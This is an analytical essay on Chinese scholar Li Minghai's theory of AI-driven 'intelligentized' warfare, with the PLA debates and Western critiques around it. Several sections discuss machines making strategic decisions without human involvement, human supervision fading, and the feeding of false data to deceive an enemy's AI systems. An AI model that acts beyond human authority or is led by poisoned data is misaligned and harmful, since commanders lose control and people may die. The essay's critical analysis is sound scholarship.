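# Li Minghai on how wars fought with artificial intelligence are won

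## Who Li Minghai is and what he means by a winning mechanism

The Chinese military scholar Li Minghai (李明海) argued in two essays of early 2019 that artificial intelligence changes what decides a war. He wrote that the side with better information won the wars of recent decades, but that in future victory will go to the side whose algorithms predict and plan better and whose machines do most of the fighting.

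Li teaches at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and writes as an individual scholar. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, knew of no formal PLA doctrine that had adopted ideas like his. They also noted that he did not coin the term "intelligentized" war, which is central to his argument.

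Li's own bylines are the safest guide to his posts, because secondary accounts vary. In February 2018 he signed a newspaper article on cyberspace warfare, Li (2018), *用智能化应对网络空间战*, as deputy director of the university's War and Crisis Response Training Center. The byline of his March 2022 article on the war in Ukraine, *认知域正成为未来智能化混合战争主战场*, lists him as a professor at the same centre, within the university's National Security College. Brent Eastwood, in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield* (2019), took him for an analyst at the army's newspaper. Masaaki Yatsuzuka, in an October 2019 commentary for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, called him an associate professor. Wang and Dotson add the rank of senior colonel and a post as deputy secretary of a university Party committee. Neither byline mentions the rank or the Party post, and Li Minghai is a common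 name, so these details may belong to another person.

His writings on war and its mechanisms run from 2015 to 2022. Wang and Dotson attribute the 2015 essay to him.

| Date | Title | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2015 | The Winning Mechanism of War and the Transformation of the Military (战争制胜机理与军队变革) | Reference News |
| 12 February 2018 | Meeting Cyberspace Warfare with Intelligentization (用智能化应对网络空间战) | Global Times |
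| 6 November 2018 | What Is Driving War to Become Intelligentized? (是什么在推动战争向智能化演变) | PLA Daily |
| 15 January 2019 | Where the Winning Mechanism of Intelligentized Warfare Has Changed (智能化战争的制胜机理变在哪里) | PLA Daily |
| February 2019 | The Winning Mechanism of Intelligentized Warfare (智能化战争制胜机理) | Qianxian, no. 2 |
| 17 March 2022 | The Cognitive Domain Is Becoming the Main Battlefield of Future Intelligentized Hybrid War (认知域正成为未来智能化混合战争主战场) | Global Times |

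PLA Daily is the army's official newspaper. Reference News belongs to the state news agency Xinhua and mostly carries translations from the foreign press, while Global Times is a nationalist tabloid under the Party's People's Daily. Qianxian ("Front Line") is the journal of the Party's Beijing committee. The website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, reposted Li's essay from Qianxian on 22 February 2019. Publication in such places means that editors found the argument acceptable, not that the high command had adopted it. PLA Daily in particular publishes officers who contradict one another on this subject.

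### The vocabulary

A "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) is the causal process by which one side defeats the other in a given kind of war. PLA writers classify wars by their dominant technology. If each kind of war has its own winning mechanism, an army that is very well equipped for one kind can still lose the next. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, summarises the classification in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a text from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In mechanized warfare, a side wins by turning matter and energy into physical destruction. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), networks, sensors and superior information decide the outcome. They make joint operations efficient, and a cyberattack can paralyse the enemy's chain of command without destroying the forces under it. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term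 for war fought mainly with AI-based weapons, command systems and methods.

That worry explains much of the effort Chinese officers put into the subject. They call this work "war design". An article in PLA Daily (2019) of 20 June divides it into five tasks: judging what form war is taking, forecasting which wars may come, finding the winning mechanism, conceiving how to fight, and working out what forces the fight requires. On forecasting, it cites Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that without it "we" could only follow the war around and be tied up by it. Wu Yongliang, a military researcher quoted in PLA Daily (2019) on 1 October, said that first-rate armies design wars, second-rate armies cope with them and third-rate armies trail behind. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) that the PLA studies war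 as "military science" and relies heavily on simulation and war-gaming to derive concepts from the technological conditions of the day. Within that tradition, it is normal for Li to set out the winning mechanism of a war that nobody has yet fought.

The American air force officer John Boyd devised the OODA loop, a term used in this literature for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side in a fight repeats. The side that completes the cycle faster acts while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has passed. An article in PLA Daily (2021) puts the length of the cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in the Nagorno-Karabakh fighting of 2020. The last figure describes drones that carry both the sensor and the weapon, which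 saves a great deal of time and does not in itself require AI. Li expects unmanned systems to shorten the cycle greatly again, and his case for machine decision-making depends on that expectation.

### How an age produces and how it fights

Li defines intelligentized warfare as integrated warfare that rests on the Internet of Things, meaning networks that link physical objects and sensors. Armies fight it with intelligentized weapons and matching methods on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, the last being what people perceive and believe. Yatsuzuka takes this definition from the PLA Daily article of November 2018, and Iida found it again in the Qianxian essay, so Li evidently settled on it. Li Shijiang and two co-authors at the university's Joint Operations College had defined intelligentized war more plainly in PLA Daily that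 July, as a form of war supported mainly by AI technologies and methods. Because Li Minghai's definition starts from a network, the characteristic asset of informatized war, a sceptic could use it against his claim that informatized war is giving way to something else.

He supports that claim with economic history, arguing in Qianxian that the way people produce goods in any period determines the way they fight. In the agrarian age they made things by hand and fought with spears and swords. In the industrial age they produced by machine and fought mechanized wars with firearms, tanks, aircraft and ships. When the information industry became the main means of production, information resources and information superiority became the main factors in victory. In the intelligent age, AI takes over calculation from the human brain and becomes the dominant way of producing, which brings a fourth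 mode of war. He describes the same history more vividly in the PLA Daily essay. In the translation printed by The Washington Times (2019), war has moved from the "bloody struggle for storming castles" to "information-driven precision decapitation operations", which are strikes on an enemy's leadership, and then to contests of high intelligence.

The reasoning is recognisably Marxist, since it holds that production shapes the rest of society. It fits military history only loosely. Li places firearms in the industrial age, but gunpowder had transformed war centuries earlier, in societies that still lived by farming and handicraft. Hsieh (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports a PLA sequence of five forms of war that gives "hot weapon" warfare its own place between swords and mechanization. Nuclear weapons also fit Li's account poorly, because they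 changed war profoundly without any new way of producing goods.

Li Shijiang and his co-authors reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument that avoids this problem. They argue that advances in science change weapons, and that new weapons then change formations, methods and theory, as gunpowder and the steam engine did. Li Minghai's longer argument gives a reason to expect a broad change, because an economy that runs on AI will supply its army with AI whether or not its generals ask for it. But to show that this army will win in a new way, he needs the particular shifts he describes in the 2019 essays: from a contest of whole military systems to an "algorithm game", from human decisions to three kinds of machine-assisted or machine-made decision, and from war led by information to war fought by machines.

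### New form or highest stage

Many Chinese writers doubt that informatized war is ending. Iida traces the disagreement through the military press. Wang Li, who works at a research academy of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that making the military intelligent builds on its informatization and will change the form of informatized war gradually. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College recalled in March 2018 that intelligentized war had once been a subcategory of informatized war, beside "digital" and "networked" war. They now called it the highest form of informatized war and said it had "sublated" informatized war, a Hegelian term for preserving a thing while going beyond it. An April article in PLA Daily (2020) also assumes in passing that informatized war will continue, listing control of intelligence, along with control of information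 and cognition, among the things that will dominate the battlefield in the era of informatized war.

The June 2019 article on war design is more useful than any of these because it gives a test for whether a new form of war exists. It divides a form of war into three components: the technology of its equipment, the organisation of its forces and the way it uses them. A change in technology is decisive and leads to changes in the other two, and a new form of war exists once all three have changed in kind. The article applies this test to recent conflicts and concludes that war is moving towards the advanced stage of informatized war, with intelligentized features growing clearer. By this standard Li's essays are forecasts, because he can point to new equipment, but in 2019 there was not yet an army that was organised around it and fought accordingly.

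Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University, worked out the continuity case in more detail. Their paper, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia and Wang 2020), examines what AI does to the units, structure and processes of an informatized fighting system. Units become more capable, and unmanned ones become cheaper. At the campaign and tactical levels, the structure becomes a decentralised network that rearranges itself during the fight, which makes it more flexible and harder to destroy. The processes speed up because AI shortens the OODA loop. Since these changes all make an informatized system work better, Jia and Wang conclude that the outcome is informatized war built on intelligent units. They add that the change strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact. The weak point in their argument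 is the premise that AI is in essence a tool that processes data by explicit rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes out the rules by which it reaches a judgment. If machines come to exercise judgment that no officer specified, "better informatized war" may understate the change.

Others agree with Li that intelligentized war breaks with informatized war. An 11 February article in PLA Daily (2020) places this break in the decision cycle. In its account, informatized operations have people in the loop and depend mainly on human intelligence, whereas intelligentized operations have data in the loop, so the opposing sides compete first for control of data. Liu (2023), a PLA colonel at the Army Training Centre, still treated the evolution towards intelligentized war as inevitable in *The New Evolution of Warfare*, four years after Li's essays.

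Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position between the camps. He wrote in *China Youth Daily* in April 2019 that AI is a kind of information technology, so intelligentized war must be informatized war at a higher level. But he also wrote that AI could transform war as deeply as mechanization, informatization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida considers this the closest the PLA's debate comes to common ground. It is also the most defensible position on the evidence the debate offers, because it separates a question of definition, whether AI counts as information technology, from a question of fact, whether better algorithms would beat a better-connected opponent. Li Minghai could lose the argument about historical ages and still be right about the algorithms.

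### The chance to overtake

Li's Global Times article of February 2018 shows the practical side of his argument about ages. He begins by objecting that American strategy documents had portrayed the United States as a victim of cyberattack, when in his view it started cyberwarfare, has the strongest capability in the world and wants a pretext to pull further ahead. He then describes American thinking as moving from war centred on networks to war centred on data and finally to war centred on knowledge, and calls this progression historically inevitable. The last stage would fully realise Sun Tzu's advice to know the enemy and know oneself.

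Li sees the United States as the front-runner in intelligentized war, too. He points to the "Third Offset Strategy", a Pentagon programme to restore the American military edge through new technology. He reads it as embedding AI and other disruptive technologies in the defence department's battle networks so that Washington can set the rules for winning the next war. He warns that an army that misjudges where military technology is heading risks a "technological generation gap" (技术代差) and, beyond that, a national security crisis. He therefore argues that the PLA should look past the current generation of information technology and try to "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), a Chinese driving phrase for passing the leader on a curve.

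He suggests trying AI in three areas. The first is command decisions, where it would improve simulation and situational awareness and compensate for human weaknesses. In the second, AI could carry out an entire attack without crews, from search and threat assessment to destruction and checking the results, and could also support operations against an enemy's thinking. The third is pairing people with unmanned weapons to combine machine speed and precision with human creativity. The article already contains much of the 2019 programme, though it does not yet mention an algorithm game.

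Li Minghai's metaphor of a trailing car overtaking on a bend depends on his theory of history, because the bend is the passage from one age of war to the next. If AI mainly improves the networks an army already has, the country with the best networks should keep its lead, and by his own account that country is the United States. Wang Li believes in continuity but still urges China to pursue disruptive technologies, on the ground that whoever makes the first breakthrough will dictate the rules. That argument supports investing in AI without relying on Li Minghai's ages of war, but it does not justify confidence that China can overtake the United States. Yatsuzuka saw China in 2019 as following trends that the United States and Russia had set. The Chinese articles he read kept citing foreign precedents, such as an American robotics roadmap of 2013 and a Russian plan for military robots of 2014.

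Within months of Li's essays, official language moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. China's 2015 defence white paper had said only that the form of war was evolving faster towards informatization. The white paper of 24 July 2019 said that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". It treated informatized war as still arriving, whereas Li describes it as giving way. Nothing connects the white paper's phrase to Li in particular. Xi Jinping had called for faster development of military intelligence at the Party congress of autumn 2017, and debate picked up sharply afterwards. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* surveys 52 Chinese articles on the subject from the three years after that congress. Later guidelines were also cautious. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* translates an account of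 them by Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. According to Xu, the PLA pursued mechanization from the 1950s and informatization from the 1990s, and Xi now wants it to develop both together with intelligentization.

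## Algorithms and command: how machines would come to make decisions

PLA writers describe informatized war as "systems confrontation" (体系对抗), a contest between whole networks of sensors, commanders and weapons. An army wins it by breaking the links in the enemy's network, so that working aircraft and missiles no longer receive targets or orders. Li argues that this contest will give way to an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), which the side with better predictions and plans will win. He calls that advantage "algorithm superiority" (算法优势) and expects it to lead to superiority in war as a whole.

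An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into an answer. In *The Chinese Way of War*, a study for the US Army, Thomas (2020) translates Li's definition as "stratagem mechanisms for resolving various issues". The word "stratagem" suggests trickery, one of Thomas's main themes, but Li may have meant the plainer "strategy mechanisms". Chinese reference works commonly call an algorithm a 策略机制 for solving problems, and translators can use either "strategy" or "stratagem" for 策略.

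### From data to victory

In Li's account, sensors collect data and algorithms turn it into a picture of the battlefield. The algorithms use that picture to predict how the situation will develop, then work out the best way to fight based on the prediction. Li argues that the side that does this faster and more accurately achieves what The Washington Times translates as "prevailing before battle starts".

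A February 2020 article in PLA Daily describes the early steps in more detail. Its author wants satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic surveillance to feed one body of data with a common clock and coordinates. Software would do most of the sorting that large numbers of analysts now do, with people assisting. A cloud computing system would then recognise objects, speech and text, connect separate reports, and interpret them using stored knowledge, rules and models.

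Zuo Dengyun gives the clearest account of the last step in an article on naval operations, which appeared in the same newspaper four weeks after Li's January essay. In Thomas's summary, Zuo wants planners to calculate the chances of success, the casualties and the ammunition in advance, test the plan, and then fight according to the program. Zuo holds that the side with more calculations beats the side with fewer, which echoes Sun Tzu. He adds that an AI advantage unknown to the enemy could let a weak force defeat a strong one.

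Errors in such a chain carry forward. If sensing went right nine times in ten, and the picture, prediction and plan each went right nine times in ten when the step before did, the whole chain would go right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Deception increases the risk, because one false input can cause errors in every later step.

Li attributes the "fog" of the battlefield to data that an army cannot process in time. Faster algorithms would clear that kind of fog, but not the kind an enemy creates on purpose. A writer in PLA Daily (2021) warned of such deception on 1 April, using the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. Even Rommel failed to predict where they would land. An algorithm that inferred intent from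 the weight of bombing would have chosen Calais, and more data of the same kind would have made it more confident. The writer expects deception to spread from people to machines as autonomous weapons become common.

Chinese writers also see this as an opportunity. In a June 2019 article summarised by Thomas, Chai Shan recommended hiding real data, inventing false data, filling the enemy's system with useless data and launching strikes to slow its computing. CNA found similar ideas in its survey of Chinese articles, whose writers expect armies to manipulate an opponent's data and algorithms and to deny it computing power. These are all attacks on a system, and better algorithms are of little use to an army that has lost its sensors or cannot trust them. The algorithm game therefore adds to systems confrontation rather than replacing it. Thomas similarly sees a possible slight shift of attention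 towards fighting algorithms but expects sabotage of systems to stay important.

### Li's phrase and algorithmic game theory

Chinese writers had connected victory with algorithms before Li Minghai did. Iida cites a 2018 article in which Li Fenglei and colleagues at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation wrote that superiority in algorithms would decide wars led by machines. Wang and Dotson connect the term "algorithm game" with algorithmic game theory, an academic field that combines computer science, game theory and behavioural economics to study decisions by participants with competing interests. They mention Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who has discussed using the theory to protect infrastructure from terrorists, plan border patrols and counter online rumours.

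Li uses the words more loosely, to mean a contest between two armies' algorithms. In the academic field, a "game" has defined players, choices and payoffs, and researchers ask what each player should do and how hard that is to compute. Their results show that prediction has limits. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, the defender will guard the correct road half the time, however good its algorithm, because there is no pattern to find.

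John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds more widely. In any two-sided contest with a finite number of options, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side can mix its choices to guarantee itself a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. That result may still be bad for a weak army, but the army can at least avoid being predictable. Better algorithms help a defender find the right mixture in complicated cases and notice the attacker once it has moved. That benefit comes from seeing and reacting quickly, so it supports Li's views on speed better than his promise of victory before the battle.

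### What quantum computers would add

Li expects quantum computing to increase the advantage further. According to The Washington Times, he says AI applied to quantum computing will produce "exponential acceleration effects" and give the PLA superiority in decision-making. Eastwood, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that Li thinks quantum computing can quickly generate new plans as the enemy's situation changes, and so keep disrupting the enemy's intentions.

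A quantum bit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, which is how Eastwood explains the speed, but this alone does not make a computer faster at everything. Measuring the bits gives only one outcome, so a useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that well only for some problems. In 1994, Peter Shor found a method for factoring large numbers that is close to exponentially faster than the best known ordinary methods, and it threatens widely used codes. Simulating molecules and materials is another promising use.

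Choosing a plan looks more like a search through many options, for which the known gain from quantum computing is smaller. To find one good option among N with no information about where it is, an ordinary computer needs about N/2 tries on average. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about 0.8 × √N steps. For a million options, that is roughly 800 steps instead of 500,000. Other researchers proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on this kind of search.

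This gain is quadratic, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of choices in a plan. A plan with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ versions, which Grover's method searches in about 2^(n/2) steps. The quantum machine can therefore handle about twice as many choices in the same number of steps, although each step may take longer. It also has to load the battlefield data from ordinary sensors, and loading can use up the time saved.

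Real planning problems have structure, so a particular one might allow a larger speed-up. Li would need to identify such a problem, and neither summary of his essay includes one. His claim of exponential acceleration fits codebreaking, which could affect a war, much better than it fits the planning he applies it to.

### The digital staff officer and three kinds of decision

The other shift Li describes is from decisions by "human brains" to "intelligent decisions" (智能决策). Wang and Dotson report that he expects some military decisions to become automatic once the "digital staff officer" (数字参谋) arrives. A human staff gathers reports, estimates what the enemy can do, drafts options and turns the commander's choice into orders. Software could take over parts of this work long before anyone trusted it to command.

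Iida gives the fullest account of Li's three kinds of decision. Human-machine decisions combine people's creativity, flexibility and initiative with machines' speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. People make the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, and machines process the data. This is the most plausible and most widely shared of Li's proposals. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* a month later that commanders who rely on their own brains would decide too late, because no human can take in so much rapidly changing information.

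Dong's argument complicates the division of labour. If people cannot absorb the data, they cannot easily check the machine's analysis of it. A commander who chooses among three plans has not considered those the software discarded, so the machine's calculations shape the decision even though a human makes it.

The second kind of decision depends on the "cloud brain" (云脑), a networked command system that connects dispersed units. It gathers information, coordinates resources and supports operations across the force. Li expects the network to reconfigure itself quickly after a cyberattack and still be able to make decisions. Civilian cloud services do something similar by keeping copies of data and programs on many machines, so others can take over when one fails.

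Copies protect a system better against loss than against corruption, because a network can send false data to every unit as efficiently as true data. Jamming can also split a network into parts that cannot communicate, and computer scientists have proved that such a network cannot both answer every request and keep all its copies consistent. A unit that loses contact must either wait or act on information that may be out of date. Armies have long dealt with this by telling subordinates the purpose of an operation, known as the commander's intent, so that they can improvise, and a cloud brain would need an equivalent.

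CSBA, an American defence think tank, argues that intelligentization is meant to give the PLA a highly centralised, and therefore potentially vulnerable, decision process. It recommends that the United States study how to attack that process. The equipment and units in Li's cloud brain are widely spread, but they all depend on one system for decisions. Li's answer to physical damage and intrusion is reconfiguration, which is less effective against an enemy who has learned how the system makes decisions.

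Li's third kind of decision is made entirely by neural networks, which learn from data. According to Iida, Li expects that further advances could let AI deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions without human involvement. Jia and Wang, by contrast, treated the AI of 2020 as a tool that processes data by explicit rules.

Self-awareness is probably the wrong condition for machines to make command decisions. A program can choose good moves in a game without being self-aware if someone has defined what counts as winning. Wars rarely have such a definition. A government may want to take an island, avoid a wider war, keep its trade and preserve its army, and it may change the order of these aims during the fighting. A self-aware machine would still need to know which aims to sacrifice, and it might not share its commander's priorities.

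Eastwood found no concrete steps in Li's essay for using neural networks to improve the cloud brain, and could not see how the system would reach ordinary soldiers. The accounts by Eastwood, Iida, Thomas, and Wang and Dotson also describe no procedure for testing such a system, correcting it or holding it to its commander's intent. Testing would be hardest at the level where Li imagines machines acting alone. Engineers can measure an air-defence system by firing at thousands of targets, but nobody can repeat a war to see whether a different strategy would have ended it sooner, and a simulated war only reflects its builders' assumptions.

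### The argument over human authority

Within months of Li's essays, several Chinese officers and researchers took more cautious positions than his. The most specific scheme came from Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, who published it in *PLA Daily* on 18 April 2019. (Thomas spells the first author's name Yuan Yi.) Their scheme divides authority by the level of the decision, as Iida explains.

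| Level | What AI may decide | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Much of target selection and permission to fire, especially in air, missile and network defence | Cases that are politically sensitive, have special aims or arise in complex conditions |
| Campaign | Part of the planning, assignment of tasks, choice of targets and allocation of resources | The remaining authority |
| Strategic | Nothing; AI only assists | Personnel, when to start and stop fighting, and weapons that could cause mass casualties |

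Yuan and his co-authors hold that people must keep the final say on strategy even if AI improves rapidly. That directly contradicts Li's third kind of decision. Li had been closer to their position in his 2018 article for Global Times, where he gave AI the kind of assisting role in command decisions that Yuan's scheme allows.

The scheme is weak where tactical decisions can have strategic consequences. An air-defence system could start a war, for example, by shooting down a foreign patrol aircraft during a crisis. Yuan's exception for politically sensitive cases covers this case, but someone has to recognise it as sensitive before the system fires. When only seconds remain, the exception protects human authority only if officers have set the limits beforehand.

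Others objected to machine command on different grounds. On 26 March 2019 *PLA Daily* published two articles that Thomas summarises. Gu Jingchao and Liu Kui warned that an enemy who worked out an AI system's logic could lead it into false judgments, and that morals and ethics could hardly restrain a system without human emotions. Wang Chunfu wrote that AI could not resolve the uncertainty that stratagems and deception cause, and that nobody knew how to train a machine to have a commander's intuition. The point about intuition depends on the technology of 2019, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The warning about deception is less dated, because an enemy can study and mislead a capable system too.

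Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces took the broadest position, calling people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", in Iida's translation, and arguing that machines could not surpass human creativity. Yet according to Thomas, Wang also described superiority in the contest of algorithms as a key to seizing control in war in the same article. Wang therefore accepted much of Li's first shift but rejected the end point of the second. These views are compatible because an army can depend on algorithms for its forecasts and still leave decisions about what to do to its officers.

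In a 7 May article, a writer in PLA Daily (2020) expected much the same development as Li but saw it as a danger. The writer warned that human supervision might weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy, and that a misjudgment by an autonomous strategic system could be devastating. The writer also doubted that countries would hold back, because each fears falling behind and so may field systems it knows to be unreliable. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

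Iida found no consensus in this debate, although most writers expected people and AI to complement each other, and many wanted people to have the final say at high levels. Writers also used three Chinese expressions for joint decisions by humans and machines.

In March 2026 China's defence ministry stated that humans must stay in charge. Taken at face value, that rules out strategic decisions by neural networks alone, but it does not conflict with Li's human-machine decisions. Whether it conflicts with the cloud brain depends on whether a person must authorise each attack or can set aims and limits and leave the rest to software. Li was forecasting what AI would become able to do, while the ministry was stating a rule for its use. It is less clear whether the rule would be followed under the pressure for speed that Li describes, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation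 would have little chance to exercise judgment, despite having the authority to decide.

### Decision aids the PLA is building

Recent evidence concerns systems that advise commanders or play through possible battles. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in the Taiwanese navy's journal, Chang Chih-wei (2026) says PLA wargaming is moving towards data-driven methods and a contest of algorithms. He says two AI decision systems, Zhanlu (戰顱, roughly "battle skull") and Xianzhi (先知, "prophet"), greatly shorten the OODA loop and can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture.

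This last ability most closely matches Li's chain from data to prediction. Taiwan's navy plans to preserve its ships by hiding them, but Chang fears that software could infer their positions from incomplete information. He advises the navy to contaminate the PLA's data, deceive its systems, and build its own AI aids for commanders who are free to act within a general order. His proposals rely on the weakness that the writer on Normandy identified. They also show why good results in a wargame do not establish how a system would perform against an enemy feeding it false data.

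A less reliable report, from the consumer technology site My Tech Myanmar, describes a "digital chief of staff", a name close to that of Li's digital staff officer. The PLA and its National University of Defense Technology reportedly developed the system from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It supposedly processes 90 intelligence reports at once and makes decisions up to 43 per cent faster than human commanders. These figures are second-hand and deserve little weight. Even if they are right, they measure only speed, and Li's theory also requires the decisions to be better than the enemy's.

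Wang and Dotson asked in 2019 whether AI could work in the confusion of real combat and whether PLA commanders would be willing to leave decisions to a computer. Wargaming software can provide some evidence on the first question but less on the second, because an officer who follows a program's advice in an exercise does not risk his troops or his career as he would in a war.

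## Speed, unmanned forces and the contest over opinion

The last shift Li described in 2019, in a passage that Wang and Dotson quote, is from "information-led" (信息主导) war to war with "machines as the main fighters" (机器主战). Li expects autonomous weapons to take over much of the fighting, with traditional manned forces beside them. According to The Washington Times, he also expects AI-driven aircraft to defeat all advanced fighter jets rapidly.

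Iida found the same expectation among other PLA writers, who think people will withdraw from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. Li Jiyong disagreed in PLA Daily in May 2020. He wrote that as long as wars take place on the ground, a clash between military systems will come down to people fighting people, and that infantry must keep its skill in close combat.

### Extreme operations

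Li calls the new way of fighting "extreme operations" (极限作战), which use AI and unmanned weapons to break the usual limits of time, space and force. In The Washington Times's translation, Li says the winning side gets warnings earlier, decides faster and extends its operations. It can then deploy and attack before the enemy does, with "a higher level of surprise".

Faster decisions achieve less when the rest of the cycle stays slow. As an illustration, suppose an army takes 10 minutes to decide on a strike and its missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. Cutting the decision to 1 minute makes that step ten times as fast, but the whole cycle falls only from 30 minutes to 21, a saving of 30 per cent. Even an instant decision would leave 20 minutes. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. The saving depends heavily on how far the weapon has to travel:

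| Weapon's travel time | Cycle with a 10-minute decision | Cycle with a 1-minute decision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 41 minutes | 18% |
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 21 minutes | 30% |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 2 minutes | 82% |

AI therefore speeds up a strike most when the weapon is already near its target, like an armed drone circling overhead. Longer reach, which Li also wants, reduces the benefit, because a weapon that flies further at the same speed takes longer to arrive. A modest saving can still matter, since a missile launcher that drives away after 25 minutes would escape a 30-minute cycle but not a 21-minute one.

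Li presents the ability to strike first as a benefit of speed, but earlier warning and faster decisions can also make it safer to wait. An army that needs only a minute to respond can hold its fire until it is sure an attack is coming. The pressure to strike first comes from the opponent's speed and from the fear that the opponent's first strike would destroy the army's ability to respond.

### Robots in Syria and Ukraine

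Li's main example of machines as fighters is a battle in Syria in late 2015. In his account, Russian forces attacked an Islamic State target with six tracked robots, four wheeled robots and a drone. He says the attack killed 70 militants and calls it the first time a mainly robotic force fought in combat.

The robot battle almost certainly did not happen. In *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016), open-source investigators at Bellingcat traced the story to a post of 20 December 2015 by Aleksandr Popov, a prolific writer on a Russian social network. Five days later the Kremlin-funded site Sputnik published a tidier version with the same location, robots and death toll. Syrian government troops had captured the position in Latakia province a few days before Popov's post, but Syrian television showed no robots there, and other reports put the dead at around 20 to 25. One of Popov's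 pictures came from a broadcast about fighting between Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and his pictures of robots came from training exercises. Bellingcat thought Sputnik might have had inside knowledge but had more likely rewritten a fake.

Better evidence on Russian ground robots was public before Li wrote, and it suggested that they performed poorly. In May 2018 the Russian military disclosed that it had tested the Uran-9, a remote-controlled robot tank, in Syria. A month later, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, the Russian researcher Andrei Anisimov told a conference that such vehicles could not perform their assigned tasks in classical types of combat. Yet in a May 2020 article in PLA Daily, Liu Weiqi still credited a Russian "combat robot company" in Syria with effective assaults.

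Ukrainian forces have since come closer to what Li described. ITC.ua's *The war of the future* reports that in an attack by Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, a flying drone struck a Russian dugout and a ground robot then attacked it with three anti-tank mines. The surviving Russians surrendered when a second robot approached. President Volodymyr Zelensky has also said that unmanned systems alone took an enemy position with no Ukrainian losses, though 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not specify the operation.

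Both accounts come from one side and concern single positions, so they do not show that robots can fight a whole campaign. The attacks support Li's forecast that machines will do more of the fighting, but not his forecast that they will make the decisions, because Ukrainian soldiers generally steer their ground robots by remote control.

### The beetle-sized drone and the swarm

Li also describes a stealthy drone the size of a beetle that scans a soldier's face, strikes the head and can pierce the brain with a payload. It closely resembles the weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons released in November 2017. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull.

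The film, or a news story based on it, is a likely source, but there is no direct evidence that Li borrowed from it. He could also have drawn on Pang Hongliang, another Chinese advocate of intelligentized warfare. Takagi (2022), in *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, reports that Pang imagined tiny unmanned systems resembling small animals that could secretly enter a president's room to intimidate or kill. Real military drones were less advanced when Li wrote. The Black Hornet, which British troops had used in Afghanistan, was about ten centimetres long and carried cameras rather than explosives.

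Li claims that a large cluster of robots may have a power "that exceeds a nuclear weapon's explosion". No plausible swarm comes close to that in explosive energy. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, so matching it would take 15 million drones carrying a kilogram of explosive each. With a three-gram charge like the one in the film *Slaughterbots*, it would take five billion.

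The comparison is less far-fetched if "power" means the number of people killed, because a drone can aim its small charge at a person. High estimates put the deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 at about 140,000. A swarm of 280,000 drones would match that total if half of them each killed one person. That success rate is very generous, since people can take shelter and defenders can jam or shoot down drones. The swarm would also leave most buildings and all deep bunkers standing. Li's comparison makes some sense as a warning about cheap mass killing, but it does not show that swarms could replace nuclear weapons in war or deterrence.

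### The danger of moving first

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, who wrote the warning about autonomous systems that PLA Daily published on 7 May 2020, treat pre-emption as a threat to strategic stability, whereas Li, who argues for speed, treats it as a way to win. Xu and Yang imagine an automated battlefield on which AI identifies targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins, and quickly designs precise strikes. They argue that when AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to react, so each becomes more inclined to strike first to avoid being caught unprepared.

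They also think AI systems will be brittle. An enemy could feed them false data, and several systems on one battlefield could interfere with one another, which would make accidents more likely.

The criticism that AI systems are brittle weakens the comparison of AI rivalry to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by rushing ahead, whatever the other does. If hastily built systems fail in combat, rushing may not be the better choice, and a government that understood this would have reason to test for longer. The dilemma lasts only while governments expect the military advantage of rushing to outweigh the failures.

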